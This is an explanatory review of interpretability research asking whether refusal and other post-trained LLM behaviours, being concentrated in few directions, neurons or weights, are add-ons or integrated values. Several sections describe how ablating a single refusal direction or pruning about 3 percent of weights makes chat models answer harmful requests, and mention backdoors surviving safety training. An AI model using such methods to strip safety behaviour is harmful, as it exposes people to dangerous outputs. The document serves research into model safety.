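# Does concentration in a few components show that a model's learned behavior is an add-on or an integrated value?

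## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and the resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which covers everything after that, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses requests for things like bomb-making advice.

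Some of the behaviors that post-training aims at are surprisingly easy to switch off from inside. Refusal is the famous case: a group of researchers reported in 2024, in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that deleting one direction from a chat model's internal activity largely stops it refusing. Many people have since read findings of this kind as evidence that safety training puts a thin layer on a network it otherwise leaves alone. In steps, the inference goes:

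1. The behavior depends on few components of the network.
2. Whatever depends on few components is something that training added late and separately.
3. Therefore the behavior is not a value the model holds.

Few writers commit to all three steps. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, a post that repeats the 2024 experiment on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comes close. Its author finds that refusal in that model is a simple feature "rather than something deeply entangled" and concludes that safety training made a "surface-level fix". The post acknowledges that confirming this would take more models and a check that general ability survives the deletion. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) argues only that safety is "precarious" if so simple a feature carries it. That claim needs only step 1, because safety can be easy to remove however the model acquired it. In *EvalSafetyGap*,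 a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept that some refusal looks modular but do not take step 2. They write that localization does not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

Step 1 is empirical once "component" and "few" are defined. Step 2 is also empirical, but writers tend to assume it. One example is the assumption, in a footnote to the 2024 post, that refusal is "developed exclusively during fine-tuning" (the later kind of training). Giving harmful requests to base models could test this. Step 3 follows only if, by definition, nothing learned late and separately can count as a value, and no experiment on a network can establish that.

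### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each input token into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. In the standard description, from a series of articles on transformer internals called the Transformer Circuits Thread, each layer in the stack contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each of these two parts takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and *h* usually denotes its state at a given layer and token. After the last layer, the model converts *h* into a probability for every possible next token.

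An attention layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For example, one head might carry information about the subject of a sentence forward to the verb that must agree with it. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Its units are neurons, and each neuron becomes active when *h* contains a certain pattern and then adds its own contribution to *h*. Weights are the numbers set during training, while activations are the numbers computed as the model processes a particular text. "Component" can mean any of these parts that can be studied alone: a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a direction.

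Post-training changes the same weights. In the standard sequence that Ulurmak and Kurban describe, developers first train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Direct preference optimization skips the separate scoring model and trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly. These methods don't normally add a new part to the network, so "added" in step 2 has to mean that training changed the existing weights in a way whose effects someone can separate from the rest.

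### Directions, ablation and patching

A direction is a vector in the same space as *h*, and the commonest recipe for finding one is short. Take two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in the property of interest. Run the model on all of them, record *h* at a chosen layer and token, average within each set, and subtract:

r = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

Suppose *h* had only two entries, averaging (4, 2) over harmful requests and (1, 2) over harmless ones. Then r = (3, 0), because the averages differ only in the first entry. In the 2024 work, the researchers computed one such vector for every layer, using *h* at the last token of the instruction. They kept the vector whose removal most reduced refusals on a separate set of prompts.

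The difference of means picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets of requests, including differences it wasn't meant to measure. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in being requests the model is about to refuse, so the resulting direction blends the two. The 2024 post notes that its "refusal direction" might stand for harm, danger, or nothing a person would recognize. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* later reported distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found them almost at right angles in a multilingual model, with the signal for harm in the middle layers and the change that produces the refusal growing toward the late ones. Recognition (the internal signal that a request is harmful) and response (what the model does about it) therefore have to be looked for separately, and a result about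 one need not hold for the other.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing the effect. To ablate a direction r, researchers subtract the part of *h* that lies along r, at every layer and every token. In the toy example, this changes a state of (5, 7) to (0, 7), leaving the second entry unchanged. Researchers can also add r to *h* to see whether the behavior appears where it normally would not.

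There are several ways to ablate a neuron or a head. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a large body of text. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both can put the network into states that never occur in ordinary use. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of the component.

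Patching avoids most of that by using an activation the model produced on another prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the output of one attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the head carried some of the difference between the prompts.

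These causal tests are stronger evidence than observing that a neuron activates on harmful requests, but they establish less than people often conclude from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a part matters to a behavior without settling what the part does. The paper draws a parallel with birdsong. Silencing one song region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the song at once, but a permanent lesion in the same region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. Similarly, after researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate for it, by an amount that varies with the input.

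Concentration is the degree to which a behavior depends causally on a small share of components. Any claim about it must state the level of description, because a function can be spread over many neurons and still occupy a subspace of only a few directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for functions that occupy separate neurons and for functions that separate only after a rotation or other linear transformation of the activation space. Networks that fail the first test often pass the second. Redundancy also complicates measurement, because if several components can each produce a behavior, removing any one of them changes little.

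### A behavior and a value

Refusing is a behavior, while caring about harm, if a model can do that, is a value, and the two would appear in different situations. A model that cared would presumably point out a flaw in a hospital's software that exposed patient records, even though nobody had asked it for anything forbidden. It would also sometimes answer questions that a cruder rule would require it to refuse, such as when a nurse asks what dose of a common drug is dangerous.

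A model's outputs alone don't show whether a learned behavior is an add-on or an integrated value. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, lists ways a model could reach the same compliant answer: a stable representation of the value, a heuristic that responds to signs of a test, a refusal circuit, a shortcut to reward, or deliberate deception. Zare borrows Aristotle's contrast between the virtuous person and the merely continent one, who does the right thing against inclination. On this account, a disposition is value-like only if it holds across superficial changes in the situation, persists when there is no approval to gain, and fits with the agent's other commitments.

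Other definitions of a value lead to different answers. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines the values of AI systems as "behavioural traits expressible through LLM generations". That definition is workable for an experiment, but it counts any dependable habit of refusing as a value, which makes step 3 false by definition, whatever the network looks like inside. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its Claude models to have, sets a much more demanding standard. It describes good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply them. The dispute over add-ons is only meaningful under a demanding definition of this kind.

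### Five markers of integration

An add-on is a behavior that does not shape the model's other behavior and whose removal has little effect on the rest of the model. An integrated behavior draws on and shapes much else in the model, carries over to new situations, and lasts. "Integrated" therefore covers several properties, each with its own test.

| Marker | The question | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
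| Origin in pretraining | Does the base model already show the behavior, or its ingredients? | Give base model and assistant the same prompts |
| Collateral damage on removal | What else gets worse when the components go? | Ablate, then measure unrelated abilities |
| Breadth of effects | Does the same machinery shape conduct elsewhere? | Strengthen or weaken it and look at distant tasks |
| Extension to new situations | Does the behavior reach cases unlike the training examples? | Split the principle from the surface features that came with it |
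| Persistence | Does the behavior survive training toward other ends? | Train further and test again |

The five need not agree, as backdoors show most clearly. A backdoor is a behavior that experimenters deliberately train into a model so that a hidden trigger sets it off, so it is clearly an add-on. According to the 2024 refusal post, work at Anthropic suggests that one such behavior also lies along a single direction. Yet Zare cites experiments from the same year in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. So a behavior can be late, narrow, apparently concentrated and very hard to train away. This is in tension with the view of Askell and colleagues, who expect merely imposed values to be brittle and genuinely held ones to be robust. They may be right about values in general, but persistence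 alone cannot show which values a model genuinely holds.

Breadth is also distinct from collateral damage. A habit of writing formal English affects every answer a model gives, yet someone could probably remove it without harming the model's arithmetic. Very narrow training can also produce a broad effect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even where that does not serve the person. A model that learns this rule may generalize to being the sort of entity that puts covering itself first, which would be a broad effect but not the value its trainers intended.

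Origin is perhaps the weakest of the five guides to whether something is a value. People get most of their values from their upbringing, and nobody concludes that those values are not their own. A base model also learns many things in pretraining that no one would call values, such as the spelling conventions of its sources.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has a useful design for testing extension. Models saw a series of choices by a user in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For example, the user might consistently prefer an option that was harmless and formal in style over one that promoted justice and was informal. The test questions then swapped the pairing, so a model predicting the user's next choice had to follow either the value or the style. Nine models followed the value at an average rate of 0.30, and all nine were below the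 0.50 expected from guessing. The experiment measures what models infer about a user from examples in a prompt, so it is weak evidence about the models' own values, but the same method of pairing two things and then separating them would work for a behavior that post-training put in.

### What a finding of concentration is worth

Suppose step 1 is true of some behavior. How far should that move anyone toward calling it an add-on? The answer depends on a ratio of two probabilities, the likelihood ratio:

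P(concentrated | add-on) / P(concentrated | integrated)

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding concentration if the behavior is an add-on, divided by the chance of finding it if the behavior is integrated. Multiplying the odds of an add-on before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterward.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 behaviors are add-ons and 100 are integrated, and 90 of the add-ons and 85 of the integrated behaviors are concentrated. The ratio of the two rates is 90/85, or about 1.06. Of the 175 concentrated behaviors, 90 are add-ons, so finding concentration raises the estimated probability that a behavior is an add-on only from 50 percent to 51 percent. "Most add-ons are concentrated" is true here but almost useless for telling the two kinds apart. If the add-ons stayed the same but only 10 of the integrated behaviors were concentrated, the ratio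 would be 9, and a concentrated behavior would have a 90 percent chance of being an add-on.

The answer therefore depends on the denominator of the ratio, which studies of refusal alone cannot supply. There is reason to think it is not small. Saha and colleagues, in work unrelated to safety training, find separable subspaces across vision models, language models and recurrent networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that, in one 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the neurons tied to one domain of ability hurts that domain more than ablating another domain's neurons does, under all three ablation methods. Neither result shows that ordinary abilities depend on a single direction, so the ratio for that extreme form of concentration could still be well above 1. But the field's methods also favor finding concentration. *A Circuit for Plural Reference*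 (2026) describes the field's aim as tracing a prediction to "a sparse set of components", and a search for small sets will tend to return them whether or not the behavior is integrated.

The five markers can disagree, so each also needs its own ratio. For example, concentration might be decent evidence that a behavior can be removed cleanly but almost no evidence about whether it came from pretraining.

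Better evidence comes from measurements on which the two accounts predict different results. *MENTIS* (2026) may offer one. If preference training merely taught a model to refuse, the model's internal states should change most on unsafe prompts. Across four model architectures, however, the geometry of those states shifted more on safe prompts, where there is nothing to refuse. *MENTIS* interprets this result cautiously, which is appropriate because a shift in geometry need not mean a matching change in the model's behavior.

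## How concentration is measured and how the measures mislead

Step 1 of the inference is that a behavior depends on few components. The number of components a researcher finds depends on the kind of component they count, the coordinates they use to describe the network, and the test a component has to pass to be counted.

### Sparse in one sense, spread out in another

How concentrated a change looks can depend heavily on the level at which it is measured. Reinforcement learning, for example, looks like a small change when measured by the number of weights it alters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes direct preference optimization. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights had not changed, whereas supervised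 fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Repeating the reinforcement learning while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced almost the same model.

The changes were spread across the layers, with a similarly small share of the weights changing in nearly every matrix. The updates also had high rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can push its output. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an update that changes only the 1,000 diagonal entries alters 0.1 percent of the weights but can have rank 1,000, while an update that adds the same number to all million entries has rank 1. The real updates resembled the diagonal case, with an average rank over 99 percent of the maximum in the four models whose rank the researchers report.

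Even the count of changed weights depends on the number format. Models usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds coarsely. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 to register, but a typical step of reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. So about 99 percent of weights look unchanged from one step to the next, although about 99 percent of all weights receive a nonzero training signal. The paper also cites earlier work in which this sparsity disappeared when training used only 32-bit numbers.

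Although rounding accounts for much of the headline percentage, the location of the changes has some structure. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) treats low precision as amplifying the visible sparsity, not as determining where the changes fall, and reports that they avoid the weights carrying a matrix's main directions more than chance would predict. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in a run with a different random seed, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

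The sparse updates appear in models trained on mathematics as well as in models trained on human preferences, so they are not specific to safety training and can hardly show that a value is an add-on.

### The choice of coordinates

To find the parts behind a behavior, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Many had concluded that single neurons make poor units for this, so they turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Circuits were small when researchers counted features but large when they counted neurons.

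In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced most of that gap to where in the MLP layer earlier comparisons had measured. An MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, which mixes them into the vector that the layer adds to *h*. Earlier comparisons had counted the coordinates of this mixed vector. One active neuron writes to thousands of those coordinates at once, so its effect looks spread out. Arora, Wu and colleagues counted neurons before the mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap between neurons and learned features.

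Their test task was subject-verb agreement in the base model Llama 3.1 8B: after "The secretaries near the cars", does the model prefer "have" to "has"? They scored each circuit in two ways. Write *m* for the strength of the preference for the right verb, and "nothing" for a model with every component held at its average activation:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

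completeness = [m(model without circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness, because it produces the full preference on its own, and 0 on completeness, because removing it eliminates the preference. About 200 neurons came close to both scores.

Grammatical agreement comes from pretraining and plays a part in almost every English sentence the model writes, so it is about as far from an add-on as a behavior can be, yet it still has a small circuit. This result raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio from the previous section. It is hard to say by how much, because the test covered four sentence templates, which is much narrower than refusing harmful requests, and because 200 neurons are not the same as one direction.

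Concentration also depends on how developers build the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Both kinds of model learned these behaviors in the same stage of training from the same kind of data, so concentration can differ 16-fold even when the behavior has the same origin.

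### Necessary or sufficient

Suppose two attention heads produce a behavior, and its strength is

output = max(head 1, head 2)

with both heads at 1. Removing head 1 leaves max(0, 1) = 1, so nothing changes, and the same holds for head 2. Removing both brings the output to 0. Either head alone is enough for the full output. A researcher who ablates one head at a time will report that no head matters. One who looks for the smallest set whose removal abolishes the behavior will report two heads, and one who looks for the smallest set that can produce it will report one.

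The counts change again if the heads combine differently, for instance through their minimum or their sum:

| Test | Maximum | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads whose removal, one at a time, changes the output | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fewest heads whose removal abolishes the output | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewest heads that give the full output alone | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The three tests agree only for the sum. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines these three arrangements as OR, AND and ADDER gates.

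*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. "Noising" copies activations from a run without the behavior into a run with it, and tests what is necessary to maintain the behavior. "Denoising" copies the other way and tests what is sufficient to restore it. When applied to one component at a time, noising misses both inputs to an OR gate, and denoising misses both inputs to an AND gate.

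The smallest number of components whose deletion stops a behavior matters most for the add-on debate, but it can be far smaller than the number the behavior depends on. If a behavior needs a hundred components in sequence, deleting any one of them stops it, so the measure is one even though the mechanism has a hundred components. An experiment in which deleting a single direction stops a model from refusing therefore identifies a bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much of the model feeds into that bottleneck.

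A small set of components can be enough to restore a behavior without being the whole mechanism. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head and a later neuron. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects everything upstream of it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that patching identifies a sufficient "control handle", which researchers often then describe as the mechanism.

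In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by how much patching each one raised the probability of a contrasting long answer, then steered the model through the top-ranked heads. In three chat models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering a sparse set of heads could induce refusal, reduce flattery, or make the model answer in verse. Few people would conclude that a model's grasp of verse is an add-on, so control through a few heads is weak evidence about whether refusal is one.

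### Self-repair

Real networks often behave partly like the maximum case. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and tracked the score of the model's top answer. A later attention layer often contributed more to that answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower its score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so a layer that directly contributes 10 points to an answer would appear, under ablation, to contribute 3. The model compensated in this way despite being trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout disables random parts of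 a network during training and so rewards having backups.

Counting the components behind a behavior can give a badly wrong answer, as a case from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, shows. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads contribute most to producing "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only about 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact model. Its remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with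 them removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranks a true backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examines only the intact model.

Whether such components are really spares is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they don't switch on at all. Working with true-or-false judgments in four chat models, they first found one or two neurons per model that carried a little over half of the effect. Instead of simply deleting that signal they varied its strength λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component *r* to the verdict then followed a straight line:

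E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the signal, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. In an invented example with own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in normal operation, which opposes the verdict, and +1 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compared only these two states would conclude that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule in both. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one. The framework also implies that setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average correspond to different values of λ, which vary from prompt to prompt, so two ablation studies of the same neuron may remove different amounts of signal.

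*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) complicates the single explanation. Removing ten heads one by one from a small model, Pythia-410M, produced both a growing backup response and a release of suppression. Cutting only those heads' direct input to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response.

The two accounts differ on what it means when a behavior survives ablation. If the model has spare components, the behavior is more spread out than single ablations suggest. If the ablation only released a counterweight that had opposed the ablated component, the behavior may be as concentrated as it first seemed, and what survives is a side effect of the ablation. So when half of a behavior survives an ablation, that doesn't prove the surviving half is located in other components.

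### The search for a safety region

Attempts to find the weights responsible for safe behavior face all of these difficulties. A developer who knew which weights these were could freeze them so that later training would not erode the model's refusals. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su et al., 2026) sets three criteria for such a "safety region". Reliability means that changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. Locality means that changing the region does not affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability means that different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region. Earlier work had tested the first two to some extent but not the third.

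Li and colleagues therefore ran four published methods on several sets of harmful prompts, ten for the main comparison. One set came from each method's original paper, and they sampled the other nine from a public safety collection. The first method scores single weights, using either of two formulas called SNIP and Wanda. SafeNeuron scores neurons, and SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers. NLSR works on LoRA weights, a small add-on set of matrices that developers can train while leaving the original weights frozen. To compare the ten resulting regions S₁ to S₁₀, the authors used intersection over union:

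IoU = |S₁ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|

The overlap between the ten regions is the number of components found in all of them divided by the number found in at least one. The researchers then repeated the comparison after removing from each region the components that the same method ranked as important for ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after the subtraction |
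|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.39 and 0.45, but 0.01 on Mistral | 0.08 and 0.09, but 0.001 on Mistral |
| SafeLayer | Layer | Could not reproduce | Could not reproduce |

The authors describe the overlap as low to moderate against an ideal of 1, but it is far above chance. Ten random picks of 1 percent of a model's weights would have practically nothing in common, while SNIP at that threshold scores 0.29 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. An IoU over ten sets can also be low when the sets share most of their weights. If each region consisted of a shared core making up 80 percent and a remainder found in no other region, the score would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29. The true core could be anywhere between 29 and 80 percent of each region, which is not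 stable enough for a developer who wants to know exactly which weights to freeze.

The drop in overlap after the subtraction, from 0.62 to 0.16 for SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, is better evidence about integration. Subtraction can only shrink the union, so roughly three quarters or more of the neurons common to all ten regions, the most dependable part of the "safety region", must also have ranked as important for ordinary instructions. This is fairly weak evidence against a cleanly separable module at the level of neurons, because the model has to understand a request before refusing it, and even a crude refusal habit would use the neurons that process English.

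SafeLayer's first stage locates where recognition of harmful requests emerges, by finding the layers where the model's internal states begin to differ between harmful and harmless ones. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with all ten prompt sets. The second stage looks for the layers that control the response. It scales the weights of candidate layers up or down and counts how often the model wrongly refuses innocent requests, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts for this stage, and different prompt sets identified different layers.

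Li and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. There may be no well-defined region, because the relevant circuitry is distributed and varies with the input. They add that a region might exist with only a rough boundary, or that other neurons might take over when someone freezes it. Alternatively, current methods may not be good enough to find the region.

The methods are sensitive to their prompts, which gives the second reading some support. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the overlap seemed to stabilize as more prompt sets from the same collection were added, and the last one lowered it by only 3.3 percent. Adding the original paper's set last instead lowered it by 23.7 percent. With SNIP and Wanda, prompt sets closer in meaning also gave more similar regions. The scores evidently reflect the topic of the prompts as well as whatever the model uses to refuse.

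Low overlap between circuits would not prove that they are separate mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs under the same conditions. Yet connections found under one condition worked under the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. When several routes can do the same job, small differences in the input can change which one the search procedure picks.

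The corresponding test for safety would be to use one set of harmful prompts to find a region, disable it, and see whether the model stops refusing a very different set. Li and colleagues measured only how much the sets overlap and left the relation between overlap and actual safety for later work. The evidence on freezing a safety region during further training is mixed. They cite two teams that found it preserves safety and one that found it does not stop fine-tuning attacks.

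They also looked only at weights, not activations. Many weights can each contribute a little to a single direction in *h*, so refusal could depend on one direction even without a stable set of safety weights.

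## Refusal of harmful requests

The view that concentrated behavior is an add-on began with research on refusal, which is still the best evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from two 2024 papers, one about a direction in the model's activations and the other about a small share of its weights. Later work has revised both results without overturning them.

### The evidence from 2024

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the full paper behind the 2024 post, covers 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model's direction came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but erasing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. They also refused harmless requests when the direction was added.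 Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The pattern held whether developers had aligned a model by fine-tuning on examples or by preference optimization.

The paper also reports minimal effect on the models' other abilities, which makes the add-on reading appealing. But this is partly because the researchers selected for it. They had a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, and one of their criteria for choosing among them was that the model's other behavior should change little. It is informative that every model had such a vector, but Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidates had large side effects.

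Erasing the direction also did not always stop a model from withholding harmful answers. Developers often put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation, and Llama 2's system prompt includes explicit safety guidelines. Without the system prompt, Llama-2 7B with the direction erased gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of the requests in a standard test, but with the prompt it did so for only 22.6 percent. For Llama-2 70B, the rates were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. System prompts had little effect on Qwen models, and Arditi and colleagues doubt that the content of the prompts fully explains the difference between the model families. Still, Llama 2 evidently had some way of withholding harmful answers that did not need the erased direction.

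The second paper, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), looked for the weights behind refusal in two Llama 2 chat models. Refusing a request also takes ordinary abilities, such as understanding it, so the researchers scored every weight on both refusals and ordinary instructions and selected those that mattered only for refusals. These made up about 3 percent of the weights. A similar method isolated about 2.5 percent of the ranks. Without these parts, the models went from answering none of the harmful test requests to answering over 90 percent, while average accuracy on six general tests fell only slightly.

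The separation step was essential, because when Wei and colleagues pruned the weights that scored highest for safety without first setting aside those that ordinary tasks need, general ability suffered as well. A doorbell needs both the house's power supply and its own button, but a search for parts that the bell needs and the lights don't will find only the button. Similarly, finding the 3 percent shows that refusal has some parts of its own, but reveals little about how much it shares with everything else.

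Three percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, so a "sparse" set of weights can still be large. The six general tests cover things like reading comprehension, common sense and school science, so a model could still score well on all of them after becoming less likely to warn someone about a dangerous plan.

Wei and colleagues then froze the safety-critical weights and trained the models further. Freezing them protected refusal only against small changes, and they suggest that further training may build new pathways around the frozen weights. If they are right, refusal could be easy to train away even if it were spread much more widely.

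### What else the models lose

Removing the refusal direction does little other damage to the model, with the main exception of lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues measured this drop in seven chat models. They compared the difference-of-means direction with one they trained by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

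| Model | Intact | Without the difference-of-means direction | Without the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The trained direction reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by about 40 percent on average, so a good part of the drop came from a crude choice of direction and is not evidence of how refusal and truthfulness are connected. Every model still lost between 1.8 and 4.4 points. A general loss of caution might explain the remaining drop, because some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a cautious answer is often the right one.

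Testing whether a model still judges right and wrong as well after its refusal is removed bears more directly on values. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran this test on several models, and the results for two of them differed sharply. In OLMo-3-7B, removing the refusal direction left accuracy on moral judgments almost unchanged, at 0.73 against 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions left it at about 0.747, and the loss grew with the strength of the intervention. OLMo-3 is a weak test case because it refused only a quarter of the requests in this experiment to begin with. Llama refuses much more reliably, and removing its refusal direction affected more than refusal. The general ability tests that Wei and colleagues used would not have detected this.

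### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for whole families of refusal directions. They call such a family a cone. An N-dimensional cone contains every nonzero vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are at right angles to one another and every vector in the cone controls refusal. With two b's the cone is a quarter of a plane, and any arrow within that quarter works. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Effectiveness declined as they added dimensions, and it declined faster in small models. They suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more distinct directions.

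Two perpendicular directions may still not have independent effects. Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of a perpendicular pair and found that the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore trained directions to meet a stricter condition, that erasing either one should leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several together had more effect than erasing one, and erasing four or more had more effect than erasing the original direction. Combining difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that those are repeated measurements of one signal.

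The cones are good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but they are hardly any evidence against concentration. Gradient descent finds directions that would control refusal, and the model may not use all of them. Even if it uses all five dimensions, they are only about 0.1 percent of the 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the search may have missed other kinds of mechanisms, because it trained every direction on the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with the original direction.

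Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, tasks the model cannot do, questions that treat it as a person, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with about the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing information or deflecting.

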